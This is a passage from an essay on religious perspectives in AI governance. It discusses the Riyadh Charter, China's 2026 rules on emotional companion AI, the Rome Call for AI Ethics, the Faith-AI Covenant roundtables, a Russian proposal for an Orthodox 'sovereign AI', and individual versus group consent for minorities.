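The charter does well on consent, since every member government approved it, but its record on participation is mixed. ICESCO held regional workshops in Muscat and Rabat, and 23 states took part in the Muscat workshop. It describes the participants as officials, academics, AI experts, business people and members of civil society, but does not mention jurists. ICESCO and the Saudi authority later wrote, in the journal abstract of *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), that the charter was praised as a "moral and strategic compass"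 at the Doha session of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy. That praise was for a finished text and does not show that the academy helped write it.

In December 2025, the two organisations signed an agreement to put the charter into practice, according to ICESCO (2025). Gulf Times' *ISESCO announces launch of Riyadh Charter on ethics of artificial intelligence* mentions a proposed monitoring committee. The committee would be more credible if people outside the governments concerned could bring complaints to it.

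### China's restrictions on humanlike AI

China restricts humanlike AI more than any of these agreements do, and its regulators did not appeal to religion. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on 27 December 2025 and took comments for a month. It and four other government bodies adopted the final version on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. The aims in the first article of the official draft are healthy development of the industry, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations.

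The rules cover programs that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to interact emotionally with users. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final text, shows several changes from the draft.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Programs covered | Those that interact emotionally with users | Only those that do so on an ongoing basis, which excludes customer service, study aids and work assistants |
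| Children | Emotional companions allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives for minors, and a guardian's consent for other companions if the child is under 14 |
| Elderly users | No imitation of the user's relatives | Guidance on healthy use, clear warnings and prompt help |

Companies must tell users that they are talking to AI and let them leave easily. After every two hours of continuous use, companies must remind users who show signs of dependence how long they have been talking. They may not design a program to replace real social contact, flatter users excessively or make them emotionally dependent. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, but officials can order a company to stop offering a service.

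Many religious objectors would welcome these rules. Lukyanov wanted users to be told that they were talking to AI, and Friedman worries about machines that crowd out human company. The Chinese regulators reached similar conclusions because they were concerned about dependence and harm, concerns that people of any religion can understand. This supports Rawls's view that religious objectors can often get what they want by appealing to public reasons.

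The rules would not meet all of their objections. They cover a companion that uses only text but not a humanoid that silently stacks shelves, even though many Muslim jurists forbid building one. China deals with physical robots separately. The law firm Han Kun (2026) lists draft rules on digital human figures and new standards for humanoid robots, which address physical safety and responsibility.

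The change for elderly users matters most to the widow whose son offered her a program that spoke like her dead husband. If she was old enough to count as elderly, the draft would have stopped companies from selling it to her. The summary of the final rules includes no such ban, so a company could apparently offer her the program if it avoided making her dependent. A Confucian who accepts such programs at memorial rites might prefer the final version.

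The Chinese rules also show that secular rules are not always neutral. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University argues in a 2026 comparison of Chinese and American approaches to artificial intimacy that laws in New York and California treat AI as a neutral tool. They let adults decide what relationship to have with it and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. She thinks China's approach treats users as vulnerable members of families and communities, and deliberately builds social values into AI. Both approaches are secular, but they rest on different ideas of what a good life requires.

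China's rules require companies to follow "socialist core values" and forbid using AI content for "illegal religious activities". A rule that makes sense only to people who accept a particular political philosophy fails Rawls's test, as does one that makes sense only to people who accept a particular religious doctrine.

### From Rome to Hiroshima

Religious leaders have also tried to agree on principles among themselves. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, IBM, Microsoft and others signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020. It commits signatories to transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. It cites the equal dignity of all human beings in the Universal Declaration, and says people should know when they are dealing with a machine. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in 2023.

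In July 2024 representatives of eleven religions met in Hiroshima, where Buddhist, Hindu, Sikh, Shinto and other leaders signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The organisers chose the city because the atomic bombing there had shown the destruction technology can cause. IBM reported that Darío Gil, then its head of research, said "the world's major religions are uniting" on the issue.

The leaders in Hiroshima agreed to a text that Catholics and technology companies had written four years earlier, and they had little chance to shape it. Nothing in its six principles comes specifically from Buddhism or Shinto, and a company can follow all of them while building a perfectly lifelike android.

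Later multifaith texts are similar. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action* reports that participants at an Athens meeting reaffirmed five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good. *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (Dumont, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates, former heads of government and religious leaders adopted a declaration in Rome in July 2026 that also appealed to human dignity. Like Gabriel's search for shared values, looking for common ground leaves out what is distinctive about each religion, so signatures from many religions do not show that anyone has dealt with their particular objections.

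### The Faith-AI Covenant

The Faith-AI Covenant, a newer project, brings religious leaders into direct contact with companies that build AI. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities held the Covenant's first roundtable in New York on 30 April 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI sent representatives. CP24's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) lists Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint churches, Sikh and Baha'i organisations, and a Hindu temple society among the religious participants. *Plans for Global Roundtables Focus on Moral Boundaries of AI* adds the Catholic Archdiocese of Newark and the New York Board of Rabbis, and reports that the meeting was private.

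Joanna Shields, a former technology executive and British minister who chairs the project, hopes it will lead to norms that companies follow. The covenant will be voluntary and have no legal authority. The New York meeting does not seem to have produced any agreed principles. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part, said that religious communities have different priorities.

More roundtables followed in Paris in June and in Nairobi on 13 October. Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable* (2026) reports that Christian, Muslim and interfaith leaders discussed young people's well-being, radicalisation and how AI represents African languages and values. On 3 December, the day before a fourth meeting, in Singapore, Al Bayan still described the covenant as a way to help draft an ethical framework. The organisers plan to finish with a summit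 in Abu Dhabi.

In *Why faith leaders must be at the table*, Dana Humaid Al Marzouqi, who runs the alliance, argues that religious leaders belong in these discussions because young Africans now ask AI questions they once took to parents, pastors, imams and elders. This is a good reason to hear from pastors and imams, and also from the young people, who may have gone to a chatbot because they didn't want to ask an elder.

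Critics doubt that the meetings address the right question. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told the Associated Press that they were "at best" a distraction. Dylan Baker, a research engineer, complained that participants in such talks assume companies will build these systems and discuss only how to make the results good. That is a serious problem for act-based objectors, because a jurist who thinks nobody should build a humanoid gains little from a meeting about how humanoids should behave. The organisers could answer that voluntary talks are better than none while laws lag behind. That answer would be more convincing if they published what each participant asked for and how the companies responded.

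### Whom to invite

Choosing participants is difficult because many traditions have no single leader, like a pope, who can speak for all their followers. A Hindu temple society in New York can describe its members' concerns, but it cannot speak for Hindus in Varanasi and may never have claimed to.

How people understand "religion" already affects who is invited to take part. In *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane argues that people who think of religion as a rule book favour traditions based on scripture, above all Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Tomoko Masuzawa, a scholar of religion, adds that Hindus and Buddhists did not think of themselves as belonging to clearly bounded religions before European scholars classified them that way.

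The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity Discussion Draft* (2026) has separate entries in its contents list for Catholic, Muslim, Jewish, Hindu, Eastern Orthodox, Latter-day Saint, Buddhist, Sikh and Shinto concerns, among others, but none for Confucian, Daoist, African or Indigenous ones. A Cree thinker who wants to treat machines as kin would therefore have no obvious entry to comment on.

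Organisers can reduce the problem by inviting several people from each tradition, including some who disagree, and by asking for their reasons instead of treating them as delegates who can commit millions of others. Al-Bura'i and Kharif together would tell a committee more about Islamic law on robots than either could alone. But this works better for discussion than for voting, since nobody could say how many votes each person should have.

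### When states use religion

Governments may also use religious ethics to justify control. In January 2026 Mikhail Ivanov, deputy chairman of the World Russian People's Council, called for an AI that would rely strictly on the canons of the Russian Orthodox Church, and argued that Western models carry "alien values". The businessman Konstantin Malofeev proposed a sovereign Russian AI that would be trained on "correct" sources and operate within a sovereign Russian internet, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet that relayed a report by The Moscow Times. These sources include the Gospel, Pushkin and Dostoevsky, but also the *Domostroi*, a sixteenth-century guide to running an obedient household, and the nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin.

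A chatbot that explains Orthodox teaching to people who choose to use it would be no more objectionable than a church library. Malofeev's proposal is different because it combines religious texts with nationalist ones and a closed internet. A Russian Baptist, an atheist or an Orthodox critic of the war in Ukraine might find it hard to get another answer. The outlet that reported the proposal opposes the Russian government, but the proposal would be troubling even as Malofeev described it.

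This doesn't discredit every religious contribution to AI rules, because governments can use secular language in the same way. Officials in China already decide which religious activities are legal, and many Protestants there worship in unregistered house churches. A companion program that prayed with one of these worshippers might break the ban on content that conducts illegal religious activities. In both countries, people's freedom to criticise a rule, challenge it in court and use something else matters more than whether the rule mentions God.

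### Dissenters and minorities

A unanimous vote of 53 governments can hide disagreement among the people they govern. ICESCO's member states are home to Christians, Hindus, Baha'is, people with no religion, and Muslims who reject their government's interpretation of Islam. An appeal to "Islamic values" may give officials a reason to ignore these people. ICESCO says it wants an inclusive process, but its account of the workshops doesn't show how a dissenter could have changed the text.

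Global rules can protect both believers who object to humanlike machines and those who accept them by giving rights to individuals rather than religious authorities. If a Muslim patient may refuse a humanoid nurse, the right should belong to her and not to a council of scholars, so that another Muslim patient can accept one. The same approach would let a Sikh engineer decline to animate a Guru without letting clergy decide what every Sikh may watch.

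Individual rights do not cover every case. If a company copies the voice of a dead Yolŋu singer, he can no longer refuse, and his relatives may have duties to him that a buyer of the recording does not share. Te Hiku Media's licence for Māori recordings also depends on decisions a community makes together. Rules about ancestors, sacred names and shared languages therefore need some form of group consent. They should also address who decides for the group, and what happens when a granddaughter wants to hear the voice again but her uncles have said no.
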